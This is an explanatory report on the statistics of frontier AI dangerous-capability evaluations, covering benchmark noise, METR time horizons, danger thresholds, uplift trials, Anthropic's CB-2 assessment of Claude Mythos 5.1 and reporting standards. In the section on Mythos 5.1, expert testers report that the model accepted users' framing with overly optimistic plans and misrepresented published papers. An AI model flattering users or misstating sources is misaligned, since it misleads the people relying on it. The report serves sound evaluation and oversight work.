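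Harder tasks help distinguish model generations only until models solve those too. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the results to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

Evaluators can also measure how much a model speeds up human work. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment reduces the chance that one group has better programmers. But everybody worked on the same script, so recruiting more people would not show how much the speed-up varies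 from task to task.

### When the test changes

A new version of a test can change which model scores higher. When Anthropic updated its Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings, it ran two models on both versions.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

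Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 3 points on the old version of the test and trailed it by 4 on the new one. Mythos 5.1's score is slightly higher than Mythos 5's old score but slightly lower than its new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these deviations meaningful, and they may well be noise. It was right to run both versions on the same models, because otherwise nobody could tell a change in the models from a change in the test. Since one model's score fell on the new version and the other's rose, no single adjustment would convert old scores into new ones.

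A better scaffold can improve a model's result more than a new model generation does. On Anthropic's task of speeding up low-level computer code, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Mythos Preview's best was 399-fold. If Anthropic had switched scaffolds between the two models, the improvement would have looked very different.

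Small corrections to an evaluation can also make its scores hard to compare across model generations. While preparing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that its software had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million, so it reran Opus 4.6. It also found that it had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong. The corrected scores for older models may not match the ones in earlier cards.

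Removing items from a test can change scores in ways that are hard to predict. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview started from 50 categories of browser crash, with five trials for each. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 trials mostly measured how well it could exploit those two. Anthropic then ran a version without those bugs, and Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than it had on the original. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and did better when it had to explore others.

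The model behind a product name can change too. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Between October 6 and November 5, most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. These scores measure refusals, but a similar shift in refusals on a dangerous-capability test would look like a change in what the model can do.

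The best way to tell a change between model generations from noise is to rerun the old model alongside the new one, with the same test items, tools, limits and grader. Developers therefore need to keep old models available for testing after withdrawing them from sale.

### Pooling tests into an index

Combining many tests may help when each is too small to show a change. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) puts about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much like the hierarchical models described earlier. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, so the index can still be used when old tests become too easy.

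In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used the index to see whether progress was speeding up. It drew one straight line through its best models' scores up to a chosen breakpoint and another from there to Mythos Preview, then divided the second slope by the first. The same scores gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint.

The ratio varies so much because the later line has few data points. Suppose the index had been rising by 1 point a month and the previous model came out two months before the new one. If the breakpoint is the previous model, a 1-point error in the new model's score changes the ratio by 0.5. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's error bars are "quite large" because few of the company's benchmarks are hard enough for that model.

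Those error bars may still be too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and based the error bars on the spread of the results. Leaving out a fifth of the benchmarks changes a score less than choosing a whole new set would. For a simple average, the spread would be half the true standard error, because $\sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.5$. The index isn't a simple average, but its error bars should also be too narrow unless Anthropic rescaled them.

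Anthropic ran a useful check on whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was released. It refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. It concluded that the trend had steepened, but attributed this to human research rather than help from AI.

An index also shows little about any particular skill. A dangerous skill could improve a lot while barely changing an average of several hundred benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the public Epoch index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

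### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as a length of time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert would take on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. In a simple form, with $t$ as the human time,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

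The model succeeds half the time when $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families. Because tasks in a family are related, the suite gives less information than 230 independent tasks would. Horizon estimates are least certain for the strongest models, because these models fail few tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

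METR's intervals also omit the uncertainty in the human times, which are estimates, often based on a few people and sometimes on none who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

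For example, a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could really have a horizon of 4 hours or 23. Yet the doubling time, the time it takes for horizons to double across model generations, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Much as in a paired comparison, an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount cancels when a tester compares one model with another. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

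The same increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

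A trend over many models can be much more certain than the change between two of them. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that time horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, though it treats the human task times as exact. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.6 in three months. If two models were released three months apart and each horizon was uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, their intervals would overlap heavily. To test whether the newer model had improved, a tester should resample the task families many times, refit both models' curves on each resample, and compute an interval for the ratio of the two horizons.

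## Comparing a noisy score with a danger threshold or a human baseline

To claim that a model has reached a danger threshold (ruling the capability in), a developer needs the lower end of the score's interval to be above the threshold. To claim that the model has not reached it (ruling the capability out), the developer needs the upper end to be below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer can't support either claim.

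People often mistake a failure to show that a model has a capability for proof that the model lacks it. Reading "no significant difference" between two models as "no difference" is the same error.

### A line at 20 of 40 tasks

Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that can solve at least half of hacking tasks of a certain kind. The developer tests each model once on 40 such tasks and adds the safeguards if it solves 20 or more. A model with a true success rate of 45% is below the threshold but has about a 32% chance of solving at least 20. A model with a true rate of 55% is above the threshold but has about a 21% chance of solving fewer than 20.

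A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would have only a 4% chance of solving 26 or more tasks, and the same chance of solving 14 or fewer. The developer can therefore rule the capability in with 95% confidence at 26 or above, and rule it out with the same confidence at 14 or below. Any score from 15 to 25 is inconclusive.

| True success rate | Solves 20 or more | Ruled in | Ruled out | Inconclusive |
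|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 0% | 81% | 19% |
| 45% | 32% | 1% | 13% | 86% |
| 55% | 79% | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 81% | 0% | 19% |

A model's true score has to be about 20 points from the threshold for this test to have an 80% chance of showing which side it is on. With 160 tasks, 10 points would be enough.

These figures apply to a threshold that covers all tasks of that kind. If the threshold were solving half of these particular 40 tasks, the developer could determine whether the model reaches it by running them repeatedly.

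### Safety margins

With a safety margin, the developer acts at a score below the danger threshold, so that a dangerous model still gets safeguards if it has an unlucky run. The size of the margin should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $P$ be the probability that the model is over the threshold, given its score. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, which leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, which restricts a harmless one. Doing nothing costs $PM$ on average and acting costs $(1-P)F$, so the developer should act when

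$$P > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 10%. The table applies this rule to the 40-task test, using the earlier Beta posterior, which assumes that every true rate was equally likely before the test.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance is above | Lowest score that triggers action |
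|---|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% | 26 |
| Equal | 50% | 21 |
| 3 times | 25% | 18 |
| 9 times | 10% | 16 |
| 19 times | 5% | 15 |
| 99 times | 1% | 13 |

Nobody knows precisely how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the score at which to act changes little with the estimate. Changing the estimate from 9 times as bad to 99 times as bad shifts that score by only three tasks.

The margin also has to cover systematic error. If the developer thinks an attacker's better tools would add 10 points to the score, or four tasks, the trigger should fall from 16 to 12. But if several similar models have solved about 8 tasks each, a score of 16 is more likely to be luck than the table implies, and the developer could reasonably set the trigger a little higher.

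### The burden of proof

One view is that a developer should act only when it has statistically significant evidence of danger, because safeguards have real drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and biological safeguards can similarly hinder legitimate research.

This rule is biased towards release, most of all when the evidence is weakest. On the 40-task test, a model with a true rate of 60% would score below 26, and so not trigger safeguards, about two thirds of the time. On a ten-task test, it would take at least nine successes to trigger safeguards, and the same model would fall short 95% of the time. A developer that wanted to release its model could improve its chances by running a smaller test.

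The opposite rule is to act unless the test rules the capability out. This gives the developer a reason to run larger tests, but small ones would often trigger safeguards. On a ten-task test with the line at 50%, two successes are enough to trigger action. A model with a true rate of 20%, far below the line, would trigger it 62% of the time. With five independent tests like this, at least one would trigger action 99% of the time. With the line at 20%, no result could rule the capability out, since even ten failures leave an upper bound of 26% on the true rate.

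According to the cost table, waiting for significance makes sense only if a false alarm is about 19 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe of a pathogen test. It is much more plausible that a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, in which case acting on every upper bound makes sense. That rule would still be burdensome for a developer that has many tiny tests, so an inconclusive result should be a reason to add test items as well as to be cautious.

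Developers have used both rules. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. In one of its DNA design tests, though, the line for even "low concern" is meeting every criterion for all ten pathogens with at least one method. If a model using a given method had an independent 90% chance of success on each pathogen, it would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time.

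A developer can also respond to a score with only some of its precautions. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* points out that developers already make many decisions in the grey area before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in weapons work. More levels would mean more chances to cross one by luck, but each mistake would matter less, because the developer would wrongly add or omit only one set of precautions.

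### Tests that can settle only one claim

The threshold is for a dangerous ability, and the test is only a proxy for that ability. Even if the model's true success rate on the test were known exactly, a rate far from the threshold might not show whether the model has the ability.

An easy test is better for ruling out a capability, because a model that fails it probably can't do the harder real task, while a hard, realistic test is better for confirming that a model has the capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, since the questions are multiple choice and easier than real laboratory work. If it scores higher, it might have that ability, but the developer would need further tests to find out.

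The standard gives full credit only to developers that state such score ranges, justify them and disclose whether they set them before running the test. Developers should also decide in advance which statistic to compare with the threshold. In another of STREAM's invented results, a model has a mean score of 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and a best run of 68.8%. If the 60% threshold applied to that test, a developer could rule the capability out by using the mean but not by using the best run.

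Anthropic had a result like this with Claude Mythos 5.1. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and measures influence on simulated people, not real ones. That judgment is reasonable if a high score was never strong evidence of danger. But a developer could dismiss almost any high score if it looked for such flaws only after seeing one.

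In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. She is a biochemist who writes on AI and biology with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In one of her examples, a model can find errors that testers have inserted into published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment failed. The two skills probably overlap, but a developer that claims the second because its model showed the first is making an inference, and a narrower confidence interval wouldn't make that inference safer.

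She isn't criticizing the tests. A developer that knows which part of its argument it measured and which it inferred also knows which test to run next.

### Human baselines

Developers often use human performance as the threshold, for example by asking whether a model does better than expert virologists. This makes a score easier to interpret, but the human score is also an estimate. The standard error of the difference therefore has to include the errors in both scores, as it does when comparing two models.

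Suppose five experts average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points between them. The standard error of their average is $15/\sqrt{5}$, or 6.7 points. With only five people, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so a 95% interval for the true expert average extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, from 21% to 59%. If a model scored 50% on 40 questions, its 10-point lead over these experts would have a standard error of about 10 points. A developer that treated the 40% as exact would be too confident in the comparison.

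Most of the uncertainty about the experts' score comes from which five people took part, so adding questions would not reduce it much. Recruiting 20 experts instead of five would halve the standard error of their score.

The people and the model may also have taken different tests. Reflection compared its Beam model with experts who had answered only the questions in their own specialities, while Beam answered all of them. This makes the experts look better than they would on the full test. Low pay or a short time limit would make them look worse, and the model would then look more dangerous. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report how they recruited and motivated people and how much time they gave them.

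Some gaps are so large that run-to-run noise and small test sets don't matter much. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against an expert reference of 31%, and 52% on the text-only virology questions, against 21.1%. It beat the expert reference on all four of Reflection's biology knowledge tests, but Reflection kept its "Limited" rating for biological risk, mainly because other open models are about as capable. All 13 models in the comparison beat the experts on the pathogen test.

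Crossing the human baseline triggered no action, so the baseline wasn't a threshold in practice. Reflection had some reason not to treat it as one, because knowledge tests don't measure laboratory skill. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a "ratcheting" effect when developers rely on comparisons with other models. If each new model only has to be no more dangerous than the last few, the whole group can become dangerous without any model failing the comparison.

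### Can novices do more with a model?

An uplift trial directly measures how much AI models help people, which a model's own score doesn't show. The trial gives some people access to the models and compares their results with those of people without access.

Reflection's 20-person trial lacked that comparison, because everyone used either Beam or Kimi K3. Yet Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The low scores suggest that most novices would struggle. But one of the ten Beam users had a non-zero score, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would make some progress is 39%.

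*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices working with and without AI on questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a science background worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer coding tasks, and most of them did one task each, either with AI or without it. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

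| Test | Internet only | With AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The lower end of the interval is far above 1, the value that would mean no difference, so the study shows a benefit on tasks like these.

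How far the result extends to other novices is less certain, since ten people answered all the written questions. Alternating between conditions was a good way to use so few people, because it largely cancels out each person's general ability, but it doesn't make those ten people typical. Some participants had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts. The lead over experts on the virology test is only 5.5 points, much smaller than the lead over unaided novices, so errors in the expert baseline matter more.

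The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who used them. A developer that compares a model's own score with an expert baseline may therefore overstate what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

### A laboratory trial with few successes

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everybody worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the production of a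 virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI access, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If a developer's threshold were a doubling of novices' success rate, this result would not show whether AI access had reached it.

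The interval is wide because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The work turned out to be much harder than either group expected. At the 6.6% success rate observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

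In the individual cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, but that analysis leaves out people who dropped out after learning their group, so randomisation protects it less well against bias.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, including two outside the main outcome. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. They planned this analysis only after seeing how rare successes were. With only five tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on the prior, although their alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

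The AI group was more consistently ahead on partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This suggests that AI helped people get started and move forward, although the 22 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

AI models could still help novices in the laboratory, despite the trial's result. On the main outcome, the trial rules out roughly a tripling but not smaller effects, and only for mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also doesn't contradict the large effect that Zhang and colleagues found, because their study measured answers rather than laboratory work with cells, DNA and viruses.

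### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2.

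The CB-1 decision put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold, but it applies the safeguards anyway, so the exact scores mattered little. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a long virology task with a cutoff of 0.80. That difference could easily be noise, but a score of 0.79 would hardly have changed the decision.

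The CB-2 decision is a claim that the model has not reached the threshold, so it depends on whether the evidence could rule out the capability. The main evidence was as follows.

| Evidence | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by chemistry experts | 3 people | Two rated the model's help at specialist level, one gave it 0 out of 4 |
| Ratings by biology experts | A small panel | Median of 2 out of 4 |
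| Planning exercise on a crop disease | 5 teams, 16 hours | Graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |
| Designing RNA sequences | 8 attempts, compared with 57 people | Above the 75th percentile of the people |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | 8 attempts in each of 5 conditions | Better than a specialised protein model |

Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on both automated tests. Anthropic calls each test "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a weapons designer would need the skill it tests, but also many others. Failing scores would have helped rule out CB-2, but because the model passed, the decision had to rest on the experts' assessments.

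The RNA comparison is also uncertain. With 57 people, a score at the observed 75th percentile could truly fall anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th. The model may also have had too little time and too few tokens. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. When Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an earlier model, it improved on every measure. The graded attempts may explain much of that gain, but a well-resourced team could supply both the attempts and the extra time.

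The planning exercise is hard to interpret for a different reason, its small size. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists, and all of them used the model. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which is if anything evidence towards CB-2. But with five teams, even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that result would happen by chance one time in ten. The exercise therefore can't show whether specialists still have an advantage. It also involved a defensive task, and the specialists weren't necessarily the world-leading experts in the CB-2 definition.

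None of the three chemists rated the model as comparable to a world-leading specialist, the rating closest to the CB-2 threshold. By the zero-success formula, up to 63% of such chemists could still give that rating. The three ratings ranged from 0 to specialist level, which also suggests that the rating depends heavily on who gives it and how they use the model.

Anthropic relied mainly on what the experts wrote, not on their scores. It listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

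- The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design.
- It accepted the user's framing and gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged it.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published papers had concluded.
- It gave unhedged estimates and laboratory plans that ignored practical limits.

This is more persuasive than the ratings alone, because experts and less specialised testers reported similar problems. A group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. But Anthropic describes errors such as guessed doses without saying how often they occurred. If it had said beforehand how many serious errors would be disqualifying, and then counted them in a fixed number of plans, outsiders could check its judgement and compare it with the next model's.

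A systematic error could also make the model look safer than it is. The experts mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version than in the final one, which it says modestly reduces its confidence.

In June, Anthropic judged that the previous model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 and reached the same conclusion. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, assumes for the purposes of the safety policy that Mythos 5.1 is strictly more capable than Mythos 5, although some of the biology experts disagreed. That assumption is sensible with so few ratings.

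Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion is still plausible, because replacing a world-leading weapons scientist is a very demanding standard and testers kept having to correct the model with their own expertise. But Anthropic reached it by judgement, drawing on a small number of experts, rather than by showing that an upper bound on the model's score was below a threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, assessed the model's ability to do AI research, but Anthropic reports no comparable outside assessment of its CB-2 decision.

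In case its judgement was wrong, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biological safeguards as Mythos 5, which restrict more kinds of research than those on its weaker models. These safeguards reduce the harm a mistaken judgement could do, though the company relaxes some of them for life scientists it has vetted.

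## How to report the uncertainty to decision-makers

A board member, a regulator or a release committee usually has to act on tests that other people ran. For each result that the decision depends on, they need to know:

- the estimate, with an interval and its level, such as 95%
- the number of items and the number of runs
- the sources of variation that the interval covers
- the change since the last model, with its own interval
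- the smallest change that the test could have detected.

The sources of variation matter because two correct intervals for the same results can have very different widths. In the earlier example with ten attempts at each of 40 items, the standard error was 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.2 for generalized accuracy. A developer could truthfully report "30%, plus or minus 2" or "30%, plus or minus 12". A committee that saw only the narrower interval would greatly overestimate how much it knew about the model's performance on new tasks.

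### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer's report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all or most of the further requirements. The table shows the criteria most relevant to uncertainty.

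| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Items | How many items the model answered | If the developer used only part of a test, also the size of the whole test and how it chose the part |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as a standard error | Also the number of runs, with the figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph |
| Alternative conditions | Results under major changes, such as different tools or safeguards, or a statement that the developer tried none | Summary statistics for each condition, or a reason for trying none |
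| Human graders | Whether the graders largely agreed | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa |
| Autograder | Whether the developer checked it against experts or another autograder | An agreement statistic and whether the check covered all the answers, or a reason for not checking |
| Falsification | Which results would have significantly changed the conclusion | Also whether the developer registered this in advance, in public or with a credible outsider |

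All of this has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. The developer can leave out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report.

The falsification criterion is meant to stop developers from changing their standards after they see the results. In STREAM's invented example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that AI access improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. The example doesn't specify whether the estimate itself or only the upper end of its interval has to reach 30 points. If the developer goes by the estimate, a model with a true effect of exactly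 30 points will fall short about half the time. A falsification condition therefore needs a rule for handling the interval.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer that never checked its autograder can still get full credit on the autograder criterion by saying so and briefly explaining why. It is useful for readers to know that nobody has checked the grades, but a high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that a test was precise or that a model is safe.

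The uncertainty criterion also requires less than a committee needs. Developers choose the measure themselves and don't have to explain which sources of variation it covers. STREAM's hypothetical example has this problem. It gives an average score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and elsewhere a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the standard deviation between runs, run-to-run noise alone would give an interval of plus or minus 5.1 points, almost the same as the example's 5.2. The interval would then leave out variation from the choice of questions, and a reader would have to do the arithmetic to find out.

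STREAM's criteria do not require developers to report an uncertainty interval for the change since the last model, or the smallest change the test could have detected. Developers that follow STREAM should add both.

### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies released these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. All three researchers had helped write the standard, so they weren't independent judges of whether its criteria are right. For most tests, two of them scored the reporting separately before all three discussed it, and the companies had a chance to object.

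Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully, but no single test came close to meeting 16. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but left out the human expert baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline without labelled intervals. So none of the three reports gave readers enough to judge whether the difference between the model's score and the experts' could be noise.

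None of the reports gave concrete falsification conditions either. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the combined results would lead to a higher or lower risk level. A forum post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes a similar complaint about Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released with Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the conclusion depended on.

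The o3 report also shows why a committee needs to know about alternative conditions. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been near its ceiling. If so, even a very narrow interval around the zero difference would have misled a committee that wanted to know whether o3 was better at virology.

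These scores describe the practice of three companies a year and a half ago. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most, and had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Some of the gaps remain, though, as in Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1.

### Official requirements and guidance

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). The phrase doesn't specify a confidence level or number of runs. Vishwarupe and colleagues also list the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the policies that have begun to formalise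 transparency duties, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes dangerous-capability evaluations as a key component of the code.

American guidance covers the statistics in more detail. In its summary of AI 800-3, NIST recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It also recommends that they specify which kind of accuracy they are estimating, because readers may otherwise be unable to interpret the result or base a decision on it.

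A companion document from NIST, AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for the whole process of running automated tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of them. According to the draft, variation from the randomness in a model's answers adds to variation from the choice of test items. The draft warns that the prompt format or the task environment can add random or systematic variation that an analysis may not account for. It also advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

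Item-level results would be especially useful for comparing model generations, because outsiders could count gains and losses and do a paired comparison. A developer can publish these results and still keep its questions secret by numbering them and listing which ones each model passed.

The Princeton researchers recommend that reports also include the variation between runs on each task and a warning that a single run doesn't establish a reliable capability. The variation would show whether a model always fails the same tasks, which developers can address more easily than unpredictable failures.

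Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers who can't show their evidence should make weaker claims. Under their rules for papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, authors would list every safety claim with its scope and any uncertainty from limited access, elicitation or later changes to the model. If they couldn't show reviewers the evidence even in confidence, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. A release committee could apply the same rule to its own staff. If a team bases a safety claim on a test that nobody outside the team has examined, the committee can treat the result as background.

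Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report evaluations of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. This is a claim about the difference between two scores, so it needs an interval as much as a claim about hacking does.

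Committees should keep propensity scores and capability scores separate, because refusals affect them in opposite ways. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen has behaved well on a propensity test, but on a capability test the same refusal hides whether it knew the answer. A report should therefore state whether the safeguards were on and how many items the model refused.

### How people misread error bars

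An error bar on a chart can represent one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) argues that AI companies mostly plot standard errors, often without labelling them. A range of one standard error either side of the score contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but he says people read it as nearly certain to do so.

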